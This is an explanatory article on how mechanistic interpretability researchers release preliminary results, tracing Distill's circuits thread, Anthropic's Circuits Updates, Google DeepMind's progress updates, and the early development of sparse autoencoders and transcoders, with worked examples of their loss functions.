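# Early release of preliminary interpretability results: norms and trade-offs

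## What counts as early release, and how interpretability came to practise it

AI researchers who work on mechanistic interpretability try to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. They often publish findings before they have finished the work, in monthly laboratory notes, interim reports or forum posts. A good example is *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, which Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, put online on 24 May 2023. It is a web page of eight short research notes from the company's interpretability team.

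The first note concerns dictionary learning, a method for splitting the activity inside a network into separate, recognisable concepts. Its seven authors had spent some months on ad hoc experiments, which sometimes gave interesting but inconclusive results and showed them that the problem would not be easy. They were building the infrastructure for a large, systematic attempt, which might still lead them to reject the method. They had found decompositions that looked simple on inspection, but nothing had persuaded them that these were the model's real parts rather than "a convenient lens which might reveal some features while obscuring others".

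This work contains hardly any results by a journal's standards, but a researcher at another laboratory about to start on the same problem would have wanted to know all of it. The authors wrote for such researchers and asked them to treat it as they would a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

Early release means making a finding public before its authors consider it complete or ready for a paper. This depends on what the authors thought at the time, not on whether the finding later holds up. A paper they considered finished is not an early release, even if it turns out to be badly mistaken. A preliminary result is one whose authors expect that further checks may change it.

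People easily confuse early releases with preprints, which are papers that their authors consider finished and post without waiting for journal review. In an early release, the authors themselves do not yet vouch for the claim, which is usually a larger gap than the lack of outside review.

Open-source release means publishing code or a model's weights (the numbers set during training). It differs from early release because a group can open-source a finished product. EleutherAI, a volunteer research collective that began in 2020, did so with GPT-NeoX-20B, then the largest public English language model.

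EleutherAI is also the best example of open collaboration, where the work is public from the start. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), in *EleutherAI*, describe the laboratory as a chat server that anyone may join. Nearly every channel is open, so a stranger can read the planning, debugging and arguments as they happen. They distinguish this open process from open access to the end products. They also contrast EleutherAI with LAION, another open research group, which did much of its work on a second, private server until the work was ready to show.

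A research group can practise either open collaboration or early release without the other. In 2022 Phang and colleagues listed interpretability among EleutherAI's topics and marked it as not yet published. Anyone who joined EleutherAI's server could presumably have watched that work, but nobody had written it up. Anthropic's team works in private but writes up some of its results before the work is finished.

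The two practices share some benefits and risks. Researchers on the EleutherAI server felt free to mention half-supported conjectures and negative results (reports that something did not work), which more traditional settings often lack. They also risked others publishing their ideas without credit. As one defence, they used early release, documenting on their blog findings that they would never write up formally. By their own account, this was not always enough, and they decided to accept the losses.

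### How much checking each form has had

The usual forms make a rough scale, from a remark that one person typed this morning to a paper that referees have passed.

| Form | State of the work | Who has checked it before readers see it |
|---|---|---|
| Forum comment | A thought, or a single quick experiment | The author |
| Lab update | Short notes on work in progress, from one team | Teammates, sometimes an editor or an outside colleague |
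| Interim report | A longer write-up of an unfinished project, with a label to that effect | The authors and whomever they ask |
| Preprint | A paper that its authors consider finished | The authors, and often colleagues who read a draft |
| Reviewed paper | A finished paper that a journal or conference has accepted | Editors and independent referees |

The right-hand column describes usual practice, and some items depart from it. The dictionary-learning note of May 2023 received helpful comments from an outside group that had already tried the approach. A note on a new way of training autoencoders, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for June 2026, lists an editor as well as its three authors. Anthropic's full papers fall somewhere between the last two rows. The company publishes them on its own site rather than in a journal, but it has also published comments on them, some from people who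 reviewed the draft manuscripts.

Not everyone agrees that the bottom row is much safer than the one above it. Distill, an online machine-learning journal run by volunteers, considered only complete articles, put them through editorial and peer review, and published the reviews of every article it accepted. Yet in the notice that suspended the journal, Distill (2021), its editors wrote that it was unclear how well peer review catches errors. They thought that informal review by colleagues was often quicker and more to the point, because the authors want it to move and the reviewers are helping someone they know rather than deciding whether to accept a paper. The editors were experienced, but they gave no figures and described themselves as burnt out, and a reviewer who is helping a friend has an obvious reason to be gentle. Still, some of the people who shaped interpretability's publishing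 habits had tried the formal route first, and it had put considerable strain on them.

### Features, superposition and the sparse autoencoder

Much of what interpretability teams have released early concerns one problem and one tool, so it helps to know both.

Interpretability, broadly defined, includes building models simple enough to read and explaining a model's individual decisions. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) reserve "mechanistic" for work on how a network solves a whole class of problems. They say we understand a network's decision-making when we can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely.

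A neural network consists of layers of simple units, called neurons, each of which outputs a number, its activation, for every input. The natural first step in interpreting a network is to examine what each neuron responds to. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) did this in *Zoom In* with InceptionV1, an image-recognition network of about 10,000 neurons, and it often worked. They found neurons that fire for curves at a particular angle, and others that appear to fire for dogs' heads from any side. But they also found one that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, with no common element that they could see. They called such neurons polysemantic. These neurons make a network much harder to interpret, because if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the one connection between them stands for twenty-five connections between meanings.

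A feature is a pattern in a network's activations that seems to represent one concept, whether or not it matches a single neuron. Researchers usually treat a feature as a direction, meaning a fixed combination of neurons. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have neurons by letting these directions overlap. In toy models this works when features are sparse, meaning only a few are active at once, so overlapping features rarely interfere with each other.

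A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that tries to undo the packing. It takes the activations of one layer, x, and rewrites them as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. An encoder works out a strength f for each feature. Then a decoder adds up the feature directions, each multiplied by its strength, to get a reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts both halves to make a single number, the loss, as small as possible. In the version that Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) gave in April of that year, with every direction scaled to length one, the loss for one input comes to this:

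loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the reconstructed ones. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features. The researcher chooses the penalty's weight, λ.

Suppose a layer has only two neurons but the network represents three concepts. Cat faces activate only the first neuron, so their direction is (1, 0). Dog snouts activate only the second, (0, 1), and car fronts activate both, (0.6, 0.8). If an image produces the activations (3, 4), you could explain them as a cat face of strength 3 plus a dog snout of strength 4, or as a car front of strength 5, since 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). Both explanations reconstruct the activations with zero error, so only the penalty distinguishes them. With λ at 0.5, the penalty is 0.5 × (3 + 4) = 3.5 for the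 cat and dog and 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 for the car, so training favours the car explanation.

(This takes the strengths as given. In a real SAE the encoder must compute them in one pass, and it does not always do that well.)

This small example already shows two weaknesses. First, an image that contains a cat and a dog side by side also produces (3, 4), so the autoencoder will wrongly encode it as a car. This mistake is tolerable if cats and dogs rarely share a picture. Second, the loss rewards understating every feature a little. If the car's strength drops from 5 to 4.75, the error rises to 0.0625 but the penalty falls to 2.375, for a total of about 2.44, which is below the 2.5 at full strength. Anthropic's team listed this effect, called shrinkage, among the things it still had to improve.

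In practice, the dictionary is very large. Anthropic reported runs with 131,072 features on small language models. In a one-layer model, raising λ from 2 to 10 cut the average number of active features per input from about 100 to about 20, but increased the normalised reconstruction error from 0.03 to 0.13. A higher λ therefore gives a shorter explanation but a less accurate reconstruction, and the mathematics doesn't determine the right balance.

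A low loss also does not show that the network itself uses the features. In the same update, the team acknowledged that it had no gold-standard way to judge a dictionary and that the loss was only a useful proxy. A year earlier, in the May 2023 notes, several of the same people had written that they did not really know what a "feature" is. They tentatively proposed a definition (the simplest factorisation of the activations) and tested it on synthetic data, where it identified the correct number of features. It was still unclear whether the definition would work as well on real networks.

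Interpretability has no settled test of success, so researchers often can't tell when they are done. A team that waited for certainty about its dictionaries before releasing results might wait for years.

### From Distill to the lab updates

Early release in interpretability goes back at least to March 2020, when Distill opened a "thread" on circuits, the small groups of connected features that carry out a computation inside a network. Distill invited short articles on single circuits or small families of features, an unusually narrow scope for a machine-learning paper, and interspersed them with comments from experts in neighbouring fields. Contributors organised the thread in an open Slack channel. Authors already in the thread decided what else to include, and an uninvolved editor stepped in if they disagreed. Distill told readers to see the contents as "early stage exploratory research"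 and said the format itself might be great or might be terrible.

The opening essay, *Zoom In*, presented its three main claims as speculative. It cited Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. Two are now textbook biology, but the third, on how cells form, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues saw value in stating a strong version of what one believes, even at the risk of such an error.

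The thread ran until April 2021, and Distill went on hiatus on 2 July. The editors had founded the journal because they believed a proper venue would win academic credit for unusual work such as interactive articles. After four years they no longer believed this, because open-minded institutions took good articles seriously wherever they appeared and conservative ones remained unconvinced. Volunteers had also spent 50 hours or more improving some of the early submissions, and they found it hard to mentor authors whom they might then have to reject. The editors concluded that most papers would do better self-published.

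Chris Olah, the first author of *Zoom In* and one of the four people who drafted the hiatus notice, was by then on his way to doing that at Anthropic. The company's interpretability site, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, opened in December 2021. The team explains there that it would previously have submitted such work to Distill and that, with the journal on hiatus, it followed the example of researchers who build a website for each project. The name refers to Distill's Circuits thread, which studied image models. The new thread studies transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models.

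Self-publishing a paper does not by itself make it an early release, and the site's best-known items from its first year and a half are long papers. The site also carried less polished material from the beginning, including videos that the team described as very rough informal talks. With the May 2023 page, the team began publishing such material as a series, *Circuits Updates*. RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automated relay of the site's feed, lists nineteen editions between then and June 2026. That is about one every two months, with two gaps of roughly half a year, although people often call them monthly. The editions have also become shorter, from eight research notes in the first to one in June 2026. Some of the early-stage material has moved into separate posts, including four that the team published between October 2024 and February 2025 and described as preliminary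 notes.

In April 2024, Google DeepMind became the second large laboratory to adopt the form. In *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, Nanda (2024) credited Anthropic's updates as the inspiration. The team wanted to share work that might interest others in the field but did not meet its own bar for a paper, and it deliberately included replications (attempts to reproduce others' results) and negative results. Several snippets tested suggestions from Anthropic's January and February updates, so at least some readers were using the notes in their own research. Google DeepMind's *GDM Interp Progress Updates* continued the series on the forum LessWrong, and a later instalment explains why the team was giving SAE research a lower priority.

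In the same month Anthropic estimated that there were perhaps 50 full-time positions in mechanistic interpretability anywhere, 17 of them on its own team. That was a rough guess in a recruiting note, and it is now dated. The field was already growing quickly, and the review by Sharkey and colleagues nine months later had 29 authors from 19 organisations. But the field's small size helps to explain why the practice caught on. One of the Distill editors' arguments against routine peer review was that most papers have an audience of a handful of researchers, the same people a journal would ask to referee them. With about 50 people in the field, that was close to true, and a note to colleagues could reach most of those able to check it. The argument gets weaker as the readership grows to include people who cannot check the work themselves.

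## What the notices on preliminary results ask of readers

The notice at the top of *Circuits Updates* has hardly changed since Anthropic's interpretability team wrote it in May 2023. The team addresses "researchers working actively in this space" and describes the contents as either new lines of work, on which it expects to publish more within months, or minor points that it will probably never turn into a paper. It asks readers to treat the results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

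You would not cite a talk at a lab meeting as an established result. During the talk, you can interrupt the speaker, ask about an odd-looking plot, and use what you know of them to decide how far to trust the answer. A stranger reading a web page can't do most of this. The team also doesn't say in the notice whether readers may cite a note, how likely a note is to be wrong, or which of the two kinds it belongs to.

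Google DeepMind's team borrowed the lab-meeting comparison for its April 2024 update and added that it expected to be wrong about at least some of the contents. It said they were not polished research "we're willing to stake our reputation on". The team also tried, where possible, to state its confidence in each result and the evidence behind it, so that readers could judge for themselves.

This last promise matters most, because it commits the authors to some work. A general warning of errors takes no effort and is nearly always true. A team that was 90 per cent sure of each of seven independent claims would still have about an even chance of being wrong about at least one, and readers need to know which claim to doubt.

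### How the authors mark what they doubt

The better notes tell readers how a result might be wrong. In May 2023 Chris Olah and Josh Batson of Anthropic presented what they called "extremely preliminary results" on features that form a continuous range, such as the angle of a curve. Their toy network split the range into separate units, and they wondered whether this splitting might be what researchers mean by features. A toy network is weak evidence for such a broad idea. But they also warned that, at the finest scale, the splitting might only show that training had failed to find the best solution, so anyone who wanted to follow up knew what to check first.

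In January 2024, Anthropic's team listed dozens of features from an eight-layer language model, with labels such as "Violence detector" and "Email spam". It compared the labels to a biologist's field notes and said it was moderately confident in them, less so than for the features it had inspected closely in an earlier paper. It also warned that it had searched specifically for features relevant to safety, so the list can't show how common such features are.

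The same issue has a more thorough example. The team had tried dictionary learning on very small networks that classify handwritten digits, expecting an easy warm-up before language models. The resulting features often looked sensible. Each matched one way of drawing a digit and raised the probability of the right answer. But the team also reported evidence against them. They had hoped that the reconstruction error would fall steeply and then level off as they added features, which would suggest that they had found the right number, but it didn't. To get the error low, they needed either about as many features as there were images or a great many features active at once. The "features" might therefore have been clusters of similar pictures. The team left this unresolved, but they gave readers enough information to argue for either interpretation.

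Some notes include a rule of thumb. In July 2024, members of Anthropic's team described trying to reproduce a result from the team's first paper, on tables that summarise what a one-layer network has learned about which words follow which. Small details of training affected the outcome more than they expected. In their best runs, 25 to 75 per cent of the entries were interpretable. They advised being suspicious of any table where less than about 10 per cent are, because the researcher may be interpreting "mirages", and added that the figures came from models of one to four layers. Such a threshold is more useful than a general plea for caution because readers can apply it to their own tables.

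### Why there is no paper

Anthropic's reasons for not writing a paper are that it is too soon or that the point is too small. Google DeepMind said its pieces fell short of its quality bar for a paper. In the same post, the team mentioned a forthcoming paper on an improved SAE design, so it was holding back its most promising result for a paper. Readers who judge a laboratory's progress from its updates are seeing the work left over from its papers.

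A team may also announce a result before it has vetted the details enough to publish them. In March 2024 Anthropic's team reported that a set of changes had improved its SAE training and made several of its earlier tips unnecessary. It didn't describe the changes, but promised to publish them "once we've vetted them further".

Five weeks later, Anthropic's April issue included a full training recipe, with equations and default settings. The authors still had not tested each decision separately, and they thought the recipe could probably be simplified in places. So the team does check its notes before release, but checking this recipe took weeks and left known gaps.

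Tom Henighan, a member of the team, defended the readiness to be wrong in an essay in the April issue. His example was caloric, an invisible fluid that physicists once used to explain heat. The theory was false, but in 1824 Sadi Carnot used it to derive the cycle that still underlies the theory of heat engines. Henighan expected the first theories in interpretability to be wrong as well, possibly including superposition, but thought they could still be useful. He may be right, but he chose caloric with hindsight. Plenty of false theories led nowhere, and nobody at the time could have told so easily which ones would be useful.

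### Problems for others, and credit for their work

Some notes contain no results. In January 2024, Anthropic's team published a list of "Random Open Problems" for outside researchers and asked readers to treat it as an off-the-cuff answer to a question about what looked interesting. Two of the six problems concern real models, and one of those is to find surprising uses of attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier words. The other four concern toy models. One of these is to come up with a toy model that demonstrably does not use superposition, in order to produce alternatives to the hypothesis on which the team had based most of its work.

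The team said it included problems that it did not expect to work on soon or that it expected to "benefit from parallel exploration". The difference matters to a small outside group, because in the second case the team, which is the largest in the subject, may be working on the same problem and may finish first. The list doesn't show which reason applies to which problem, but the issue opened with the team's three priorities for the coming months, so an outsider could guess.

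Anthropic made a clearer offer in April 2024, under the heading "Open Problem: Attribution Dictionary Learning". An ordinary SAE learns only from a layer's activations and ignores what the rest of the network does with them. Four members of the team proposed adding two terms to the loss. With x for the activations, x̂ for the reconstruction and fᵢ for the strength of feature i, as before, the new loss for one input is:

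loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ|fᵢ| + α · Σ|fᵢ · gᵢ| + β · |(x − x̂) · g|

The first two terms are the usual reconstruction error and sparsity penalty. The gradient g measures how fast the language model's loss, or prediction error, changes as each activation changes, and gᵢ is the same quantity for feature i. The product fᵢ · gᵢ roughly measures how much feature i affects the prediction, so the third term favours dictionaries in which only a few features matter to the output at any moment. The fourth term penalises the SAE when its reconstruction leaves out something the model was using. The researcher sets α, β and λ by hand.

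The authors had tried this briefly in a one-layer model. The features looked about as good as their usual ones, which they didn't consider "at all dispositive". They planned to return to the idea, but perhaps not for a few months, and suggested that someone else might look into it in the meantime. This gave an outside researcher the formula, the first result, the authors' opinion of it and a rough estimate of when they would resume the work, which is more than most papers offer in their paragraph on future work.

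Anthropic's team has also drawn on early work by outsiders. In its first issue, it credited an interim report by Lee Sharkey and colleagues, who had used sparse autoencoders to look for features. The team borrowed their measure for checking learned features against known ones, and wrote that several of its worries about standard dictionary learning pointed towards their kind of autoencoder. In January 2024, it cited outsiders' forum posts alongside its own experiments.

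Credit of this kind can recognize a substantive contribution. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, replicated Anthropic's October 2023 paper on a one-layer model and found that a large group of features that almost never fired had nearly identical encoder directions. The common direction stayed the same when he retrained from a different random start. He could not explain this pattern, and the original paper had not explained it either. In February 2024 Anthropic's team credited him with the observation and suggested that it arises because these features put nearly all their weight on a few neurons that are weakly active on every input.

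### The series from 2023 to 2026

In a copy of Anthropic's feed from 28 July 2026, two of the nineteen issues are dated 2023, eight 2024, seven 2025 and two 2026. The issues differ a good deal in content.

| Issue | Contents | Named editor |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Eight research notes, a digest of comments, reviews of outside work | No |
| January 2024 | Seven research notes, team priorities, open problems, a digest of comments, outside work | No |
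| April 2024 | Five research notes (one an open problem), job openings, a new project, an essay, reviews of outside work | No |
| July 2024 | Five notes | Yes, on each |
| July 2025 | A note on theory and a review of five papers on biology | Yes, on each |
| September 2025 | One note, which rechecks a finding from an earlier paper | Yes |
| May 2026 | One note | Yes |
| June 2026 | One note, with a link to a full paper | Yes |

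The early issues read like meeting minutes, and the later ones like short articles. The team published an issue every month from July to November 2025, and for a while it added the word "monthly" to the notice. It then went six months without an issue in which to share half-finished ideas, though it published three longer pieces on the same site in April and May 2026.

Anthropic began naming editors before it adopted the single-note format. All five notes from July 2024 list one, but the editors are colleagues from the same team, and Joshua Batson is listed as both an author and the editor of one note. A second reader surely helps with clarity but doesn't amount to independent review.

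Anthropic's researchers were still sharing tentative results in May 2026, when they looked at features that seem alike but behave differently. Two features may both respond to the word "green", yet suppressing only one of them changes the model's answer when someone asks for the colour of grass. The researchers tested whether knowing which later features each one feeds helps predict this effect. They asked a language model to rank the features in ten groups of three to five lookalikes by how likely each was to change the answer. The model scored 0.446 with the usual descriptions and 0.355 with the extra information, on a scale where 0 is a perfect ranking and guessing would average 0.5. The researchers called the improvement consistent but the problem "far from solved", which seems right given that they tested only ten groups.

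The June issue fits the notice less well, because Anthropic's note summarises a paper that already exists. The note describes an SAE that works on the average activations of a whole turn in a conversation instead of on each word separately. A judge model preferred the new features as a full description of a turn 77 per cent of the time, but they were worse for picking the right turn out of ten, with 74 per cent success against 95. The note links to "our full paper", yet the issue carries the same notice, in which the team expects either to publish more later or never to write a paper. When a team puts the same notice on everything, readers can't use it to tell an early idea from a finished study.

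### Other groups

Academics outside interpretability have adopted a looser version of these notices. In *Updates*, Artzi (2026) told readers that the first version of his group's new kind of language model, which keeps facts in an external store, was brittle and had serious scaling problems. He credited the practice and structure of his updates to Colin Raffel, another machine-learning researcher. In *Updates, August 2026*, Raffel (2026) admitted that he had hoped to share some new preprints but instead had three that were late. Both write in the first person to email subscribers, a setting much closer to a lab meeting than a company's website is.

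In interpretability, the label "progress report" can also refer to finished work. *Simplex Progress Report* (2025), a LessWrong post by the research group Simplex, covers three completed projects and the group's larger questions. Readers therefore have to read past the title to learn how far along the work is.

### What happens when a note loses its notice

The notice appears at the top of one web page, but people encounter the results in many other places. The cases below include only those where something was visibly lost, so we can't use them to estimate how often this happens.

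Anthropic's main website lists the May 2023 notes with an "Abstract" and a "Read Paper" button. The text under "Abstract" is the notice in which the team asks readers not to treat the notes as a mature paper. This is presumably due to a web template, but the notes would still look like a paper to someone skimming the company's research list.

Vendors' summaries can claim much more than the original source. Anthropic's own feed describes the August 2024 issue of Circuits Updates as "a collection of small updates", but OwnYourAI.com calls it "a pivotal moment in AI interpretability" in *Enterprise AI Analysis of Anthropic's "Circuits Updates August 2024"*.

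Caveats can also be lost because they are in footnotes. In June 2024 Anthropic's team scored 100 features by hand, without knowing which type of SAE each came from, and found no discernible difference between the types. The team warned in a footnote that its error bars were probably too narrow, because a couple of unintelligible features could shift the result a lot. Such a footnote can easily disappear when a report is converted to another format. The audio version of the *Simplex Progress Report*, for example, leaves out all eight footnotes in the original.

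A result loses more context when it is copied as code than when it is summarized. In its February 2024 list of training tips, Anthropic's team included a change to beta1, a setting that controls how much the usual training algorithm averages each step with earlier ones. By late March the team no longer saw a meaningful benefit and said so in a banner on the February page. In April Google DeepMind's team reported that it now set beta1 to zero by default, having found that this sometimes helped and sometimes made no difference. Google DeepMind had run its own test, as one should with a colleague's tip. But anyone who copies a training script gets its default beta1 without the February notice or the March banner.

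People can also keep using a name after they forget its caveat. In the May 2023 issue, Anthropic's team described "attention head superposition". An attention head is the part of a transformer that copies information from earlier words. The team trained small models on rules such as "if 0 came earlier and the current symbol is 1, predict 4" and "if 0 came earlier and the current symbol is 2, predict 5". One head can't handle both rules, because it copies the same thing from the 0 in either case. When there were more such rules than heads, the models spread each rule over several heads, and the team interpreted this as superposition.

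Two months later, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023), the team explained that two heads are enough for many of these rules. One head always attends to the current symbol and boosts the answer that goes with it. The other has no effect if there is an earlier 0 to attend to, and otherwise cancels the boost. With this understanding, the team was no longer certain that "attention head superposition" was the best description.

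By then the phrase had caught on. Outside researchers started from the May note in their own project, *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*. A commenter on their post suggested that Anthropic's team had been wrong to treat its toy model as a collection of such rules, and that the new model might also have a simpler explanation than the one in the post. One of the researchers replied that they were "a lot less impressed/interested by this work in retrospect", though some of the behaviour still seemed worth knowing about. Anthropic's team also kept the phrase, and in January 2024 used it for a different toy model, in which five attention patterns had to share two heads.

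## Three early notes that other groups built on

Three early notes had more lasting effects than the one on attention heads. They helped make the sparse autoencoder, the transcoder and the crosscoder common tools for studying language models, and surviving documents show who took up each idea and how soon.

### Sparse autoencoders

In 2022 Anthropic's team suggested three ways to deal with superposition: build networks without it, use dictionary learning to undo it in ordinary networks, or combine the two. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, tried dictionary learning and posted their first results in December 2022 in Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*.

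They began with artificial data, for which they knew the true features. These were 512 random directions in a space of 256 dimensions. Each data point combined about five of them at random strengths. To make the data more like a real network's activations, they made some features more common than others and some more likely to appear together. Then they trained an SAE on the combinations alone and checked whether its dictionary matched the 512 directions.

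To measure the match they used the mean max cosine similarity (MMCS). With gⱼ for the true features, h for their number and dₖ for the learned features, it is:

MMCS = (1/h) · Σⱼ maxₖ cos(gⱼ, dₖ)

To compute the MMCS, you find each true feature's highest cosine similarity with any learned feature, then average these values. The cosine is 1 if two features point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose the true features are the cat, dog and car directions from the earlier example, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If the SAE learns the first two exactly but gets (0.8, 0.6) for the car, the highest cosines are 1, 1 and 0.96, and the MMCS is about 0.99. Learned features that match no true feature don't affect the score, and neither do duplicates of a learned feature.

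The SAE recovered the true features with a sparsity penalty from about 0.03 to 0.3, and with a dictionary one to eight times as large as the true number of features. This slightly surprised Conjecture's researchers, who had thought the SAE might find other directions that reconstructed the data just as well. They acknowledged that there was already a proof that such a penalty can recover the true features, and that another group had recently shown autoencoders doing so under similar constraints. Their main news for interpretability researchers was that this simple method was enough, at least on toy data.

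They then tried a small six-layer language model with 31 million parameters. Nobody knows the true features of such a model, so they needed indirect signs that a dictionary was the right size. They had worked out three on the toy data. If a dictionary is too large, some of its units never activate. If the penalty is right, the reconstruction error stays flat over a range of settings. And if two dictionaries are both large enough, they should agree, because only one of the many possible sets of features is correct.

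All three plots for the language model looked different from the toy ones. No units died even in the largest dictionaries, the loss was inconclusive, and dictionaries of different sizes often learned quite different features. The researchers listed seven possible reasons and published anyway, so that others could start work in parallel and send comments. They left out their code to save the effort of preparing it.

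In April 2023 they posted a small update. They had trained SAEs on a layer with only 64 neurons in a tiny language model, and this time the plots looked much more like the toy ones. Very tentatively, they estimated that the layer had between 512 and 1,024 features, of which about 600 were easy to label. One feature responded to the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr". They now suspected that they had trained the original SAEs far too little, the second of their seven reasons.

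On 2 June 2023 a group of outsiders published a replication of the toy results and released open code for it, because Conjecture's code was proprietary. They thanked Sharkey for answering their questions. A replication on small transformers followed two weeks later. Over the summer Logan Riggs Smith found interpretable features in a six-layer model, including one for the dollar sign in mathematical typesetting code, and Hoagy Cunningham checked with an automated test that such features were easier to interpret than neurons.

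This work led to a September 2023 paper by Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They wrote that they were building on the interim report. Sharkey, who had moved to Apollo Research, supervised the project and was a co-author. The team used two open language models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, and released their code.

To measure how interpretable a feature was, the researchers gave a language model samples of text on which the feature was active and asked it to describe the pattern. Then they had a model use only that description to predict where the feature would activate in other samples. The feature's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. They scored 150 features for each method and found that SAE features scored much higher on average than neurons, random directions or directions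 from two standard statistical techniques. But the advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared by the last one. Individual scores also varied widely, ranging from −0.11 to 0.57 among the first five features in one dictionary.

Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether the features affect the model's behaviour. They used sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and the model has to supply the recipient's name. They ran the model on such a sentence and on a copy with a different recipient, and then changed a few features in the first run to the values they had in the second:

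x′ = x + Σ (f′ⱼ − fⱼ) · dⱼ

Here x is the original activation, fⱼ and f′ⱼ are the strengths of feature j in the two runs, dⱼ is its direction, and the sum covers only the features they chose to change. With these features, they needed fewer and smaller changes to bring the model's predictions equally close to the new answer than with principal component analysis, one of the two statistical techniques. This is better evidence than a readable label, because it shows that the features affect what the model does. The test covers one simple task, though, and the sparsest dictionaries couldn't bring the predictions as close, because they reconstruct the activations less accurately.

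On 4 October, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*. They studied a model with a single layer of 512 neurons, which is simpler than anything in the Pythia family. But they trained their SAEs on 8 billion sets of activations, about 500 times as many as Conjecture had used. They found that more data made the features sharper, which fits Conjecture's suspicion about undertraining. Their dictionaries had from 512 to 131,072 features, and they looked most closely at one with 4,096.

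They also checked whether the features were specific to one model. They trained a second model from a different random start, trained an SAE on it, and looked for each feature's closest match. The median correlation between a feature and its match was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Neel Nanda, who had seen the work before publication, replicated the core results and released two trained SAEs and a tutorial, so outsiders could inspect an SAE without training one.

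How much did Anthropic owe to the interim report? Bricken and colleagues gave two slightly different accounts. In their introduction, they described the interim reports as independent investigations prompted by Anthropic's own 2022 paper. In their review of related work, they wrote that Sharkey and colleagues "deserve credit for focusing on dictionary learning and especially the sparse autoencoder approach", while their own team had been exploring it as one of several options. (They also wrote that Sharkey's group had studied a one-layer transformer, when it had six.)

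The groups had plenty of direct contact. Trenton Bricken, the first author on Anthropic's paper, had commented on Conjecture's report before it came out. According to the outsiders who replicated the toy results, he had run his own replication by early June 2023. He was also the first to implement SAEs at Anthropic, and he argued for using them. The team needed persuading, because in its May 2023 notes it had worried that SAEs were more fragile than standard dictionary learning and more sensitive to their settings. By the autumn, four of the outside paper's five authors had also commented on a draft of Anthropic's paper.

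In a comment written after both papers had appeared, Sharkey said he was reasonably happy with the interim report but had some regrets. One technical regret was that he had divided the sparsity penalty by the number of features in the dictionary, so doubling the dictionary halved the penalty unless the researcher also doubled the penalty's weight. This made good settings harder to find and would help explain why the report found that larger dictionaries needed larger weights. Sharkey recalled that Smith noticed the problem while working on the September paper.

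Sharkey also wished he had left out the report's "very weak, tentative evidence" for more than 100,000 features in a model whose activations had 256 dimensions, or about 400 features per dimension. If that ratio were typical, training an SAE for a large model might cost more than training the model itself. In the update four months later, the same researchers estimated only 8 to 16 features per neuron. The two models were very different, so the estimates don't directly contradict each other, but the researchers now thought the SAEs behind the first one were undertrained. Sharkey's impression was that many people had read too much into the first figure despite all the qualifications.

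### Transcoders

"Predicting Future Activations" introduced many readers to transcoders. Adly Templeton, Joshua Batson, Adam Jermyn and Chris Olah of Anthropic's team published it in the January 2024 issue of *Circuits Updates*. The note takes up about a page, whereas Conjecture's report was long and full of plots.

A transformer contains MLP layers (short for multilayer perceptron), which process the activations for each word separately. An MLP multiplies its input by a table of weights, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, and then multiplies by a second table. If you train an SAE on the output, you may learn which features are present, but not how the layer computed them. A transcoder instead takes the layer's input and tries to predict its output through a small number of active features. With x for the input, T(x) for the transcoder's prediction and fᵢ for the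 feature strengths, the loss is:

loss = ‖T(x) − MLP(x)‖² + λ · Σ fᵢ

The only change from an SAE's loss is in the first term, where the target is now the layer's output rather than the SAE's own input. This makes it much easier to trace circuits. Suppose feature i in an early layer writes to the model in the direction dᵢ, and a feature in a later layer reads from the direction e. Leaving aside the attention layers and some rescaling, the first contributes this much to the second:

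contribution = fᵢ · (dᵢ · e)

The number in brackets does not depend on the text. If it is 0.5 and the early feature has a strength of 3 on some word, the early feature adds 1.5 to the later one. A researcher can therefore separate how the features are connected in general from what happens on a particular sentence.

Anthropic's researchers had tried three variations, covering only the nonlinear step of an MLP, the whole MLP layer, and an attention layer. The first two gave interpretable features, and the team pointed out the benefit for circuit analysis. But the team couldn't say whether the features were better or worse than an SAE's, and it had barely started on attention. It published no measurements, examples or code with the note.

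At the end of April, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders enable fine-grained interpretable circuit analysis for language models*, supplied all of these for the second variation. They trained eight SAEs and eight transcoders, with different sparsity penalties, on one layer of GPT-2 small, an open model with twelve layers. They then replaced the layer's real output with that of each SAE or transcoder and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. They expected the transcoders to do worse, since predicting a layer's output seems harder than copying it, but the transcoders did about as well as the SAEs or slightly better.

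This comparison is an easy test, because replacing the layer's output with a constant average did not make the predictions much worse either. In a harder test, the researchers replaced all twelve MLP layers with transcoders at once. The prediction error rose from 3.59 to 4.23, so the transcoders lost a noticeable part of what the layers do. They also looked at 30 features from one transcoder and found a pattern in all but one. In 20 cases, the pattern was more complex than a single word or the forms of one verb.

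In their most unusual test, a blind one, they tried to work out what a feature responds to from its connections alone, without looking at any text that activates it. Tracing backwards, they found that it drew on earlier features for semicolons, surnames, years and an opening bracket. They guessed that it fires on semicolons in academic citations. When they looked at the text, its strongest activations were on those semicolons, while weaker ones included semicolons in other brackets. They also released a blind study in which they had guessed wrong, so the method sometimes fails, though we don't know how often.

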